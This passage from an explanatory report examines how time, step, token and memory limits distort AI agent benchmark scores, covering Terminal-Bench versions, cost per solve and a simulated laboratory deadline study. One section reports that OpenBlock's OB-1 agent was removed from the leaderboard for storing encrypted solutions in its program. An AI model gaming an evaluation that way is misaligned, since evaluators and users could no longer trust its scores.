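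GPT-6 Astra is still clearly ahead when the limit is set in steps instead of minutes. It solved 22 tasks within 50 steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and no other model solved more than 10.

A time limit in minutes works as a different step limit for each model, so hy4's lower median step count for solved tasks (58, against 68 for Sol) doesn't show that it works more efficiently. hy4 typically ran out of time before its 80th step, so it had almost no chance to record a solve that needed 100 or 200. Its median describes only tasks that it could finish in very few steps. MiniMax M3 has a median of 218 partly because it had time to take that many. The fair comparison is the number of tasks solved within a step count that both models could reach.

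Steps also differ in size. One model may write a whole program in one step, while another uses a step to check a single file. Neither steps nor minutes are a neutral measure of effort, though minutes are closer to what a user experiences and steps are closer to how the agent works.

### Comparing median solved times

GPT-6 Astra's median solved time was 24 minutes and hy4's was 121. Astra's median comes from 36 solves and hy4's from about 15, on different sets of tasks, so the medians don't show that Astra is five times as fast. Of the 37 tasks that the leaderboard credits to Astra, 24 involved imitating a program. No model other than Astra and Sol solved more than nine of those. If such tasks are quick for any model that can do them, they lower Astra's median.

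The medians also exclude unsolved tasks. With its 41 unsolved tasks included, Astra's restricted mean time is between 100 and 117 minutes. The mean can only be given as a range because the half-hourly counts don't show exactly when each task was solved.

Comparing two models' times only on the tasks that both solved is a reasonable way to remove the difference in tasks. This can't be done for all 15 models at once, because two of them did not solve even the most widely solved task, fixing bugs in a processor design. Comparing each pair separately would use different tasks each time and could produce a circle in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

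The time limit also distorts comparisons on shared tasks. Suppose a fast model always solves a task in 30 minutes, and a slow one takes either 100 or 200 minutes, with equal probability. On average, the slow model takes five times as long. But under a three-hour limit, its 200-minute runs time out and only its 100-minute runs enter the comparison, so it appears to take only 3.3 times as long. The further a model's times extend past the limit, the more the comparison understates them.

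Comparing models only on tasks both solved also leaves out the tasks only one of them solved. For Astra and hy4, this excludes more than half of Astra's solves. Dolan and Moré object in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that discarding every problem that any solver failed biases the results "against the most robust solvers".

Their alternative keeps every task. They divide each solver's time on a task by the fastest time any solver achieved on it, then report the share of all tasks on which a solver came within a given multiple of the fastest time. A failure never counts as within any multiple. In the earlier example, agent B was fastest on all seven tasks it solved, and agent A took 1.25 times as long on the four that both solved. At a multiple of 1, B scores 70% and A scores zero. From 1.25 upwards, B scores 70% and A scores 40%. These scores show both that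 B is faster and that it solves more tasks.

For Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, such a profile could never rise above 69%, because 24 of the 77 tasks were not solved by any model. It would also need finer timing than a check every 30 minutes, since a task solved in 10 minutes would be recorded as taking 30 if the agent didn't report its solution. The profile would still depend on the three-hour limit.

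### What the late solves cost

Later steps cost more than early ones because the model processes a longer history each time. Li and colleagues estimate the cost from token counts and list prices.

| Hour of the run | Share of spending | Share of solves | Solve rate at end of hour | Spending per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | 9.6% | $90 |
| Second | 31% | 21% | 13.1% | about $430 |
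| Third | 51% | 21% | 16.5% | $708 |

The last column divides all spending in an hour by the number of solves in that hour. It includes money spent on runs that never succeeded, so $708 is not the cost of a typical run that succeeds in the third hour. The figure is still the right kind for choosing a time limit, because after two hours nobody knows which unfinished runs will succeed. By these estimates, stopping at one hour would have saved 82% of the spending and lost 42% of the solves.

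The estimates probably exaggerate the difference in cost between the hours. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching, which Li and colleagues did not apply. The discount would reduce the third hour's cost most, because the repeated history is longest late in a run. Li and colleagues therefore describe the roughly eightfold ratio between $708 and $90 as an upper bound.

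Running GPT-6 Astra on the full benchmark cost about $30,600, or 55% of the spending on all 15 models, yet it had at most two solves after the first hour. Its runs cost an average of $664 on each task it failed and $101 on each one it solved. If its spending was spread over the three hours in the same way as the total, the other 14 models cost about $60 per solve in the first hour and $330 in the third. Without Astra, late solves are still several times as expensive as early ones, but the $708 mostly reflects Astra's prices.

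hy4 had the latest solves of almost any model and also the cheapest. Its average run cost $3.71, and even with all its failures included, it spent only $19 for each task it solved. GPT-6 Astra spent $838. A limit in minutes is thus a poor way to control costs across models, since an average Astra run cost 107 times as much as an average hy4 run under the same three-hour limit. A limit of $4 per task would have covered hy4's average run and about 1% of Astra's.

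## Terminal-Bench: scores before and after its time limits changed

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gave every model the same three hours. The time limits in the older Terminal-Bench have changed more than once since its release in May 2025, and some evaluators have run its tasks under their own limits. These new runs avoid the main weakness of a replay, because the agents had the extra time. But few of them changed only the time limit, so it is often hard to tell how much of a higher score came from the extra time.

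### The 30-minute entry

The first version of Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks, most with a five-minute limit. OpenBlock Labs (2025) announced on September 1, in *OpenBlock secures #1 on Terminal Bench with frontier agent OB-1*, that its coding agent, OB-1, had taken first place. OB-1 rotated among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and could finish a task only when Opus 4.1 approved the result.

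About a week later, Terminal-Bench's maintainers replaced the score with a footnote until OpenBlock resubmitted. OpenBlock had allowed a flat 30 minutes per task, which raised the limit on 75 tasks, left it unchanged on 2 and cut it on 3. The maintainers believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith, but they argued that a leaderboard is useful only if it evaluates every entry equally, and that changing the time limit changes how hard a task is. By September 10, OpenBlock had resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 was back in first place.

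The maintainers later removed OB-1 from the leaderboard for a separate breach. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. The notice doesn't specify which scores this affected, so the resubmission is poor evidence of how much the longer time limits had helped, if at all. It also lists the change of time limits as cheating, but includes OpenBlock's claim that it hadn't known this was against the rules. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* instructions require entrants to use the default time limits for both the agent and the tests.

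This rule doesn't apply to researchers who publish results elsewhere. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave each run five hours on a later version of the benchmark, then compared its scores with a baseline using the same model and with the official leaderboard. The baseline comparison is fair because those runs also had five hours, but the leaderboard comparison has the same flaw as OpenBlock's first entry.

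### Mythos Preview at four hours

Merrill and Shaw released Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder version with 89 tasks, in November 2025 (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). Task contributors set the time, memory and processor limits based on what they had used themselves, and some of these limits were too tight.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model scored 82% under the standard limits, averaged over five attempts at each task, and 92.1% with four-hour limits and a set of corrections to the tasks. Anthropic described four hours as roughly four times the baseline. It wrote that the standard limits "get quite restrictive at times, especially with thinking models", meaning models that write out long reasoning before they act. It was concerned that something unrelated, such as how fast a server produces text, could hide a real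 jump in capability.

Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both ways, using OpenAI's Codex harness. GPT-5.4 went from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. The summary table in the system card shows a lead of only 6.9 points because it uses OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4, 75.1%, which came from a specialised harness.

Anthropic switched to corrected tasks and longer time limits at once, so Mythos Preview's 10.1-point gain can't be attributed to time alone. Separating the two effects requires running both the original and corrected tasks under both standard and long limits. Anthropic reported results only for the original tasks with standard limits and the corrected tasks with long limits.

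The maintainers released the finished corrections in May as version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) compared agents on the old and new versions and found that Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Code harness, gained 12.1 points from the corrections alone, more than Mythos Preview gained from the corrections and the extra time together.

Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repairs, ran 19 agents on both versions under the default limits and fitted a straight line to the results:

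predicted score on version 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on version 2.0

For a model that scored 82% on the old version, the line predicts 87.4% on the new one. By that estimate, the corrections would account for a little over 5 of Mythos Preview's 10.1 points, and the longer limits for a little under 5. This split is rough, because individual models can differ a lot from the prediction (Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line) and because Anthropic used a draft of the corrections a month before their release.

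Five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Each had a pass rate of at most 15% before the repairs and over 50% afterwards. One of them requires a single program that works in both C and Python. Its pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed only the tests. Five tasks account for 5.6 percentage points on an 89-task benchmark, so a strong model could gain that much without any extra time.

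The gains from correcting a task and from allowing more time may not add up to the gain from doing both. If a task has both a faulty test and too short a limit, fixing only one may not raise its pass rate. The maintainers changed the instructions, environment, tests, time limit, memory and processor allowance of one task, which involves training an image classifier. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 69%, but those two figures don't show which change mattered most. Version 2.1 raised the time limits on four tasks in all, so even a comparison of the two versions under their default limits includes a small change in time.

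The 92.1% also can't be compared with scores on the official leaderboard. In September 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which reproduces the leaderboard, had GPT-6 Astra in first place at 87.4%. Mythos Preview's 92.1%, from five months earlier, is almost 5 points higher, but the model had four hours per task.

### A harness gap that mostly disappeared

Buchanan and colleagues also tested the effect of time limits more cleanly, keeping the model and the corrected tasks the same. They ran OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus-2, the general-purpose harness, first with the standard time limits and then with limits 32 times as long.

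With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 29.9 points lower. With the longer limits, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and fell to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. An early abstract by Buchanan and colleagues therefore called the harness effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound", meaning that the models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus-2 but needed more time.

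That is strong evidence for these two models, since a gap caused by missing abilities should have remained after the limits were raised. The remaining 5 points could reflect a real difference between the harnesses or ordinary variation between runs. It is harder to say how much extra time the agents needed. They could stop whenever they finished, so a limit 32 times as long doesn't mean they worked 32 times as long. Comparing only the shortest and longest limits also can't show whether doubling the time would have been enough.

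The result also complicates Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's standard score for Mythos Preview came from Terminus-2, while its two GPT-5.4 scores came from Codex. If Terminus-2 slows Claude models as much as it slows OpenAI's, longer limits would help Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.4, mostly because of Terminus-2 rather than the model. This is only a possibility, because Buchanan and colleagues didn't report the same long-limit comparison for Claude.

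How much an agent can gain from more time depends on how many of its failures are timeouts. On version 2.1, 68% of failed runs in Claude Code were timeouts, compared with 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. Solving every timed-out run would remove less than a fifth of Gemini CLI's failures, unless the longer limit also changed how its agents worked. Under the 32-fold limits, few runs timed out except those of small Qwen models, but many tasks were still unsolved, and more time would no longer help with those.

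### Memory limits and time of day

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point spread caused by differences in container resources such as memory. Discussions of time limits sometimes cite this spread, but Anthropic did not vary the time limits.

A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, which ran on a more lenient service. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

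The share of runs that ended in infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement of the recommended resources to 2.1% with three times those resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the recommended resources, the solve rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no cap, the solve rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources also helped agents solve tasks. In total, the solve rate rose by 6 points from strict enforcement to no cap.

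One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install many data science packages, which can use up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight memory limit favours the second approach, much as a tight time limit favours a quick one.

Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its servers reply more slowly in heavy traffic. It called this observation anecdotal and did not measure the effect. It advised scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are documented and match.

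### Does speed belong in the score?

In 2025 the maintainers held that the time limit is part of the task, because solving a problem in five minutes is a different achievement from solving it in 30, and users care about the difference. Buchanan and colleagues took a similar view when they repaired version 2.0. They raised limits that were too low for a known-correct solution to finish reliably, but otherwise stayed close to the task contributors' intentions, because resources affect a task's difficulty.

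Time limits also discourage wasteful habits. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced Challenges, a set of very large projects with no time or resource limits. In early trials, agents readily ran a full set of tests that could take well over 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough. Under a deadline, that habit would have left them less time for the rest of the task. Deadlines also reward agents that produce a working version early, because version 2.1 grades whatever exists when time runs out (*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, 2026).

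In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic objected that a time limit in minutes makes the score depend partly on the speed of the server. The same model completes fewer steps before the limit on slower hardware and can get a lower score. A developer can reserve fast hardware for its own tests, but an outside evaluator usually can't. Anthropic said it therefore used an ordinary production server for the reported score.

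The exam comparison is a good argument for giving every agent the same limit, but not for choosing five minutes over five hours. It also works only if equal minutes give each agent an equal chance to work, which they don't if one agent's server is twice as fast. But removing the time limit hides differences in server speed, in how many steps agents take, and in how much they write.

A token limit keeps the server's speed from affecting the score, but it can still cut off runs that would have succeeded. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates on software tasks, including those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, rose by about 25% when UK AISI raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million. Anthropic's standard run of Mythos Preview allowed one million tokens per task. If the four-hour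 run kept that limit, even its 92.1% score may understate what the model could do.

Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A company choosing an agent for work that people are waiting on has good reason to count late answers as misses, if the test ran at the server speed the company will get. A government institute that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has much less reason to, because an attacker may be willing to wait. On one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a lower token limit would have made every model look incapable.

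### Eight hours for every task

Version 3.0, released in July 2026, replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones. Terminal-Bench's maintainers began telling agents how long they had for each task, and said they planned to adjust the limits in the next major release. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, a researcher at the data company who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explained that testing had shown agents failing some tasks because they had too little time or too few computing resources, not because they lacked the ability.

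Version 4.0, released in August, set a flat limit of eight hours. To choose it, the maintainers had the tasks run with far more resources than the agents were likely to need, then looked for a practical setting that would not affect scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study of memory limits, devised the method and ran the experiments. According to Terminal-Bench's release notes, frontier models now rarely or never reach the limit.

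The notes mention one exception, Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time and whose running times varied widely. It used 21.6 billion tokens across the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It also sometimes exceeded its limit on output tokens, so more time would not have fixed all of its unfinished runs.

The maintainers now number versions by how a change affects existing results. A change to the first digit means evaluators must run the agents again, a change to the second means they can regrade the saved work, and a change to the third means old results still count. New time limits change the first digit. A replay would not be enough, because it can only apply a shorter limit than the original.

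The table below compares eight models' scores before and after the change. The version 4.0 scores come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, which also gives the version 3.0 score for Claude Opus 5. The other version 3.0 scores come from the version 3.0 release notes.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | +11.2 |
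| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.8% | 12.4% | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |

Fable 5 went from a virtual tie with GPT-5.6 Sol to a lead of 7.2 points. Besides changing the time limits, the maintainers raised memory and processor limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so the new lead doesn't show that Fable 5 had been running out of time. With the published margins of ±3.8 points, the two models' scores on version 4.0 still overlap slightly. Grok 4.5's fall is even harder to interpret because it was run with a different harness on each version.

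Removing tasks can change scores by itself. Two of the eight removed tasks had become so easy that every recent model solved them on all five attempts. If Sonnet 5 always solved those two and never solved the other six, removing all eight would lower its score from 14.6% to 13.3%. On the same assumption, Fable 5's score would rise from 33.8% to 34.9%, which is only about one point of its gain. The rest could have come from the repairs, the extra memory, the extra time or ordinary variation between runs. Separating these causes would take further runs that change one thing at a time.

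The eight-hour limit may also need to change as models change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, used 19.4 billion tokens, almost as many as Sonnet 5, but finished second on the leaderboard with 61.8%. If it sometimes ran out of time, as Sonnet 5 did, the limit affects scores near the top of the leaderboard as well as near the bottom.

When most agents never reach the time limit, the solve rate also stops showing which of them work efficiently. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2%, but the full set of runs cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Snorkel AI's table lists cost and token count beside each score, but not how long the agents took.

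## Simulated laboratory decisions: when the late answers are the valuable ones

On Terminal-Bench, an agent that runs out of time usually just fails the task. An automated laboratory still has a sample in the instrument when time runs out, so its software needs a fallback, a preset action to take when the model's answer is late. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated such decisions. In its main test, late answers were worth about five times as much, on average, as those that arrived in time.

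In that test, 45% of the model's answers arrived in time, but they delivered only about 14% of the total value of its answers. This undermines the common shortcut of assuming that the share of answers that arrive in time equals the share of value delivered.

### Accept or reject

In each simulated decision, the model is given one, three or five noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles) and must accept or reject the sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting earns nothing. If the answer is late or malformed, the simulator rejects the sample.

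Barazandeh and colleagues fully specified how sample quality varies and how noisy the measurements are, so they could calculate the exact probability *p* that a sample is good. Accepting the sample earns, on average, 2*p* − 1 points more than rejecting it. They score each answer by its gain over the simulator's fallback, which is to reject the sample. An acceptance therefore scores 2*p* − 1, and a rejection scores zero even when it is correct and on time.

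Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in two modes. In fast mode it answers directly, and in thinking mode it can first reason as much as it chooses. For one fibre, the measurements implied a 99.98% chance that the sample was good. Fast mode rejected it after 0.9 seconds. Thinking mode correctly accepted it but took 3.7 seconds, which was over the 2.1-second limit, so the simulator rejected the sample in both cases.

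The exact calculation makes these decisions at least as well as any language model, so nobody needs a model for them. The simulated decisions are useful for research because the value of every answer is known, which is rarely true in a real laboratory. But they are much simpler than real laboratory work, because each one ends with a single choice and the model never has to plan several steps.

### Why multiplying the averages fails

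Let *π* be the share of answers that are valid, meaning well-formed and naming an allowed action. Among the valid answers, let *t* be the share that arrive in time, *v*(on) the average value of those answers, and *v*(late) the average value of the rest. The average value of all valid answers is then *t* × *v*(on) + (1 − *t*) × *v*(late). The shortcut multiplies that average by the on-time rate, but only the on-time answers take effect:

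predicted value = *π* × *t* × [*t* × *v*(on) + (1 − *t*) × *v*(late)]

delivered value = *π* × *t* × *v*(on)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error:

overestimate = *π* × *t* × (1 − *t*) × [*v*(late) − *v*(on)]

In statistical notation, the same error is −*π* × Cov(*T*, *v*), where *T* is 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one. The covariance is the average of *T* × *v* minus the product of their averages. It is negative when the valuable answers tend to be late, which makes the error positive, an overestimate.

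Suppose every answer is valid and half arrive in time. The on-time answers are worth 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35, so the average is 0.2. The shortcut predicts a value of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but the actual value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The formula gives the same difference, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

For a given difference in value between on-time and late answers, the shortcut's error is largest when half the answers are on time, and it is zero when all or none are. If the late answers are worse, as in some puzzle tests, the shortcut gives a figure that is too low.

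An ordinary solve rate doesn't have this problem, because it counts only answers that are both correct and on time. The problem arises when someone combines accuracy from a test without a deadline with a separate figure for speed. If a model gets 60% of questions right and answers 50% of them in time, multiplying the two gives 30%. But its solve rate under that deadline could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the correct answers are on time.

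The remedy is to record each answer's value and arrival time together. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, proposes such a measure, on-time quality, which is the average quality of all answers with late ones counted as zero.

### The replay of 1,200 decisions

To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one thinking answer to each of 1,200 new decisions. The prompt allowed 60 seconds, and all 2,400 answers were valid. They then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times and replaced every late answer with a rejection.

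With a 2.1-second deadline, 543 of the thinking answers (45%) were on time. They were worth an average of 0.051 each, compared with 0.251 for the 657 late ones. Only acceptances have any value here, and thinking mode took a median of 4.6 seconds to accept a sample, compared with 2.0 seconds to reject one. Only 45 of its 231 acceptances arrived in time, so the deadline removed most of the value of its answers.

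The amount of reasoning explains much of the pattern. In thinking mode, 96% of the answers that met the 2.1-second limit used no thinking tokens. The 540 answers without thinking were worth 0.049 on average, almost the same as fast mode's 0.050. The 148 answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.526 on average, but none of them met the limit.

Multiplying the overall averages predicts 0.073 per decision, but thinking delivered 0.023. Some of that error comes from mixing different kinds of decision, since some kinds may produce answers that are both slower and more valuable. Barazandeh and colleagues therefore grouped the decisions by sample type, number of measurements and collection batch, made a separate prediction for each of the 12 groups, and averaged the results. This lowered the prediction to 0.047, still about twice the actual value.

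The only test planned in advance compared the overestimate for thinking mode with the overestimate for fast mode. The difference was 0.0241 points per decision (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317). Almost all of it came from thinking mode, because 96% of fast answers were on time and the shortcut works well when nearly all answers are on time.

The error was even larger at 4 seconds:

| Deadline | Thinking answers on time | Thinking: predicted value | Thinking: delivered value | Fast: delivered value |
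|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 45% | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| 4 s | 70% | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 6 s | 90% | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.050 |
| 60 s | 100% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.050 |

At 4 seconds, the shortcut makes thinking look twice as valuable as fast mode, although the two delivered about the same value. At 6 seconds, on-time acceptances rose from 75 to 174, and thinking delivered more than twice as much value as fast mode. A laboratory that tested only one of these deadlines could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

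Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the replay on 300 new decisions. The overestimate appeared again, at 0.0191 (95% interval 0.0039 to 0.0341), and late answers were again worth more, at 0.206 against 0.066. However, the ranking of the two modes at 2.1 seconds reversed. Fast mode led by 0.025 in the first run, and thinking led by 0.025 in the second, with an interval that included zero. Only nine of thinking's acceptances arrived in time, so the second ranking depends on very few answers. The evidence that the shortcut exaggerates thinking's value is therefore much stronger than the evidence that either mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

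Late answers were worth more in the replay, but this doesn't show that extra thinking made them better, because hard decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain. Among decisions that were similarly close, judged by how far *p* was from 50%, late answers were still worth more than on-time ones, by 0.194 in the first run and 0.137 in the second, but other kinds of difficulty could explain that. The cause doesn't affect the calculation of what a deadline removes, but it matters to anyone hoping to get better answers by making the model think longer. In a separate test without a deadline, medium and high effort brought no detectable improvement over low effort.

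The effect also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions in fast mode, and the researchers detected no benefit from letting it think or from giving it a longer deadline.

### New answers at each deadline

A replay keeps the answers fixed, so any change in the score comes from the deadline alone. But the model had been told it had 60 seconds, and it might have answered differently if told it had two seconds. In another study, Barazandeh and colleagues therefore collected new answers to 600 decisions at each of five deadlines and stated the actual deadline in each prompt.

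This design shows what happens when the model knows its deadline, but it can't separate any change in the model's behaviour from the loss of late answers. If thinking does worse at 2.1 seconds, the model may have hurried and made mistakes, or it may have reached the same good answers too late. The replay measures only the loss from late answers.

The researchers also replayed the 60-second answers from this study, so the two methods can be compared on the same decisions. The table shows thinking's lead over fast mode in simulator points. Points depend on whether each sample turned out to be good, so they aren't comparable with the expected values in the previous table.

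| Deadline | New answers at each deadline | Replay of the 60-second answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | +0.005 | −0.008 |
| 4 s | +0.062 | +0.073 |
| 6 s | +0.105 | +0.113 |
| 10 s | +0.098 | +0.123 |
| 60 s | +0.123 | +0.123 |

With new answers, thinking's lead grew by 0.118 between the shortest and longest deadlines (98.75% interval 0.065 to 0.172). The replay gives nearly the same result, which suggests that Haiku hardly adjusted to the stated deadline. When the prompt gave 2.1 seconds, 54.5% of thinking answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, compared with 51.8% when it gave 60 seconds. By contrast, the Claude models in OWE-Bench, which had hours to work, paced themselves to fit the limit.

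A later check on 240 decisions directly compared prompts that stated the 2.1-second deadline with prompts that didn't. Stating the deadline made a difference of 0.012 to the value Haiku's thinking mode delivered, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.048. The check can't rule out a fairly large effect, because thinking delivered only 0.062 at that deadline on the full set of 480 decisions from which the 240 came.

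Other models do make mistakes when rushed. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through mathematics and programming problems and asked them to answer faster. On the harder problems, some models abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic". Replaying answers that were produced without time pressure would miss these errors.

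In both designs, the clock started when the software sent its request to the model. A laboratory's deadline starts earlier, when the measurement becomes available. Barazandeh and colleagues ran another 600 decisions with the earlier start, which added a median delay of 4.6 seconds for preparing each request and for the pauses their software left between requests. At least 96.5% of answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second deadline, and thinking had no lead at that deadline. If the clock had started at the request, 99% of the fast answers would have been in time. A faster model would not have helped much, because the delay was in the surrounding software.

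### What happens when the answer is late

Rejecting the sample is a cautious fallback and usually the right choice. In one set of 600 decisions, accepting was best in only 170, so software that always rejected would have been right 72% of the time. The model can improve on that only in the other 28% of decisions, where its thinking tended to be slow.

Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same recorded answers as if a late answer meant the sample was accepted. The prompts had never mentioned the fallback, so it could not have affected the answers. Under this fallback, an answer has value only if it rejects a sample that is probably bad. With thinking, rejections arrived sooner than acceptances, which tends to make the on-time answers the valuable ones. The shortcut then undervalued thinking at 4 and 6 seconds in both runs, but the runs disagreed at 2.1 seconds.

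Lateness also did far more harm under the new fallback. At 2.1 seconds in the first run, thinking trailed fast mode by 0.025 with the original fallback and by 0.222 with acceptance as the fallback. In the repeat, its lead of 0.025 became a deficit of 0.265. The model and its answers were unchanged. A benchmark that scores every late answer as zero avoids this complication, but its scores may be of little use for judging a system in which a late answer does damage.

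The software can also request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the fast one only if the thinking one is late. Applied to the recorded answers from the five-deadline study, this rule scored 0.052 points per decision with a 2.1-second deadline, compared with 0.035 for the better single mode. It gave no benefit at deadlines of 10 seconds or more, because almost every thinking answer was on time. Across the five deadlines, the average gain was 0.0077 points, and the rule cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test on 600 new decisions, the gain was 0.0125 points, with an interval that just included zero.

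### A busy server

Anthropic suspected that heavy traffic lowered its Terminal-Bench scores at certain times of day, but did not measure the effect. Barazandeh and colleagues measured how load affects lateness by running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor. They sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once, with a 45-second deadline.

| Thinking answers | 8 requests | 56 requests |
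|---|---|---|
| Valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival time | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Speed of each answer (tokens per second) | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Total output of the server (tokens per second) | 140 | 438 |

Each percentage is out of 72 answers, so the number on time fell from 57 to one. Total output tripled over the same range, so someone looking only at throughput would have concluded that the server worked much better under load.

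Slower generation after the first token accounted for 40 of the 48 seconds added to an average answer. At the average speed and starting time, an answer could be about 1,500 tokens long and still meet the deadline with 8 requests, but only about 600 tokens long with 56. The median thinking answer at high load had about 1,260 tokens. Fast answers had seven tokens, and all of them arrived in time at both loads.

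Under the extra load, thinking mode fell a further 0.197 points per decision behind fast mode (95% interval 0.139 to 0.255). It was already behind with 8 requests because a fifth of its answers were late or invalid, although the rest were slightly better than fast mode's.

The researchers created the bursts artificially by sending requests simultaneously, because up to 56 simulated laboratories working at their own pace, with thinking turned off, had not fully loaded the processor. They also increased traffic to the hosted Haiku model tenfold, from one request every two seconds to five per second, and its median response time did not rise. The collapse at 45 seconds is a risk for a small shared server, and a laboratory would have to test its own system to know how close it is to that point.

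### Choosing among four models

Barazandeh and colleagues then compared four Claude models on 480 decisions, with equal numbers of easy, conflicting and hard ones. A decision is easy if two simple rules based on the quality readings both get it right, conflicting if only one does, and hard if neither does. The table gives the value delivered per decision by each deadline. The exact calculation would score 0.476.

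| Model and mode | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | $0.26 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 | $5.23 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 | $18.51 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, accelerated | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 | $38.14 |
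| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 | $52.02 |

Standard Opus ranks last with a 2.1-second deadline and second with a 60-second deadline. Sonnet in fast mode is best at the shortest deadline, and accelerated Opus is best from 4 seconds on. The two Opus rows show how much serving speed matters. Accelerated Opus costs twice as much per token as standard Opus, and its answers are worth about the same when time is ignored, but it delivered more than four times as much value at 2.1 seconds.

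Opus was also slowest on hard decisions, where it had the largest advantage. It chose the best action in 88% of them, against 17% for Sonnet and 28% for Haiku, but its median arrival time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. No configuration delivered more than 0.044 on hard decisions by 2.1 seconds. Hard decisions made up a third of this test but only 2.5% of the simulated decisions in general. When each difficulty level was weighted by how often it occurs, Sonnet still led at 2.1 seconds, with 0.224.

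The right choice also depends on what a sample is worth. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet is worth its extra cost over fast Haiku if accepting a good sample gains more than about 2.7 cents and accepting a bad one loses the same amount.

The shortcut rarely led to a worse purchase. The researchers chose a model on half the decisions, using either the shortcut or the paired values and times, and tested the choice on the other half. The results differed in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of the differences was clearly different from zero. A laboratory using the shortcut would probably have picked a reasonable model but expected too much from it. All the hosted models came from one provider, and the comparison took about an hour, so other providers' models, or the same ones on another day, might rank differently.

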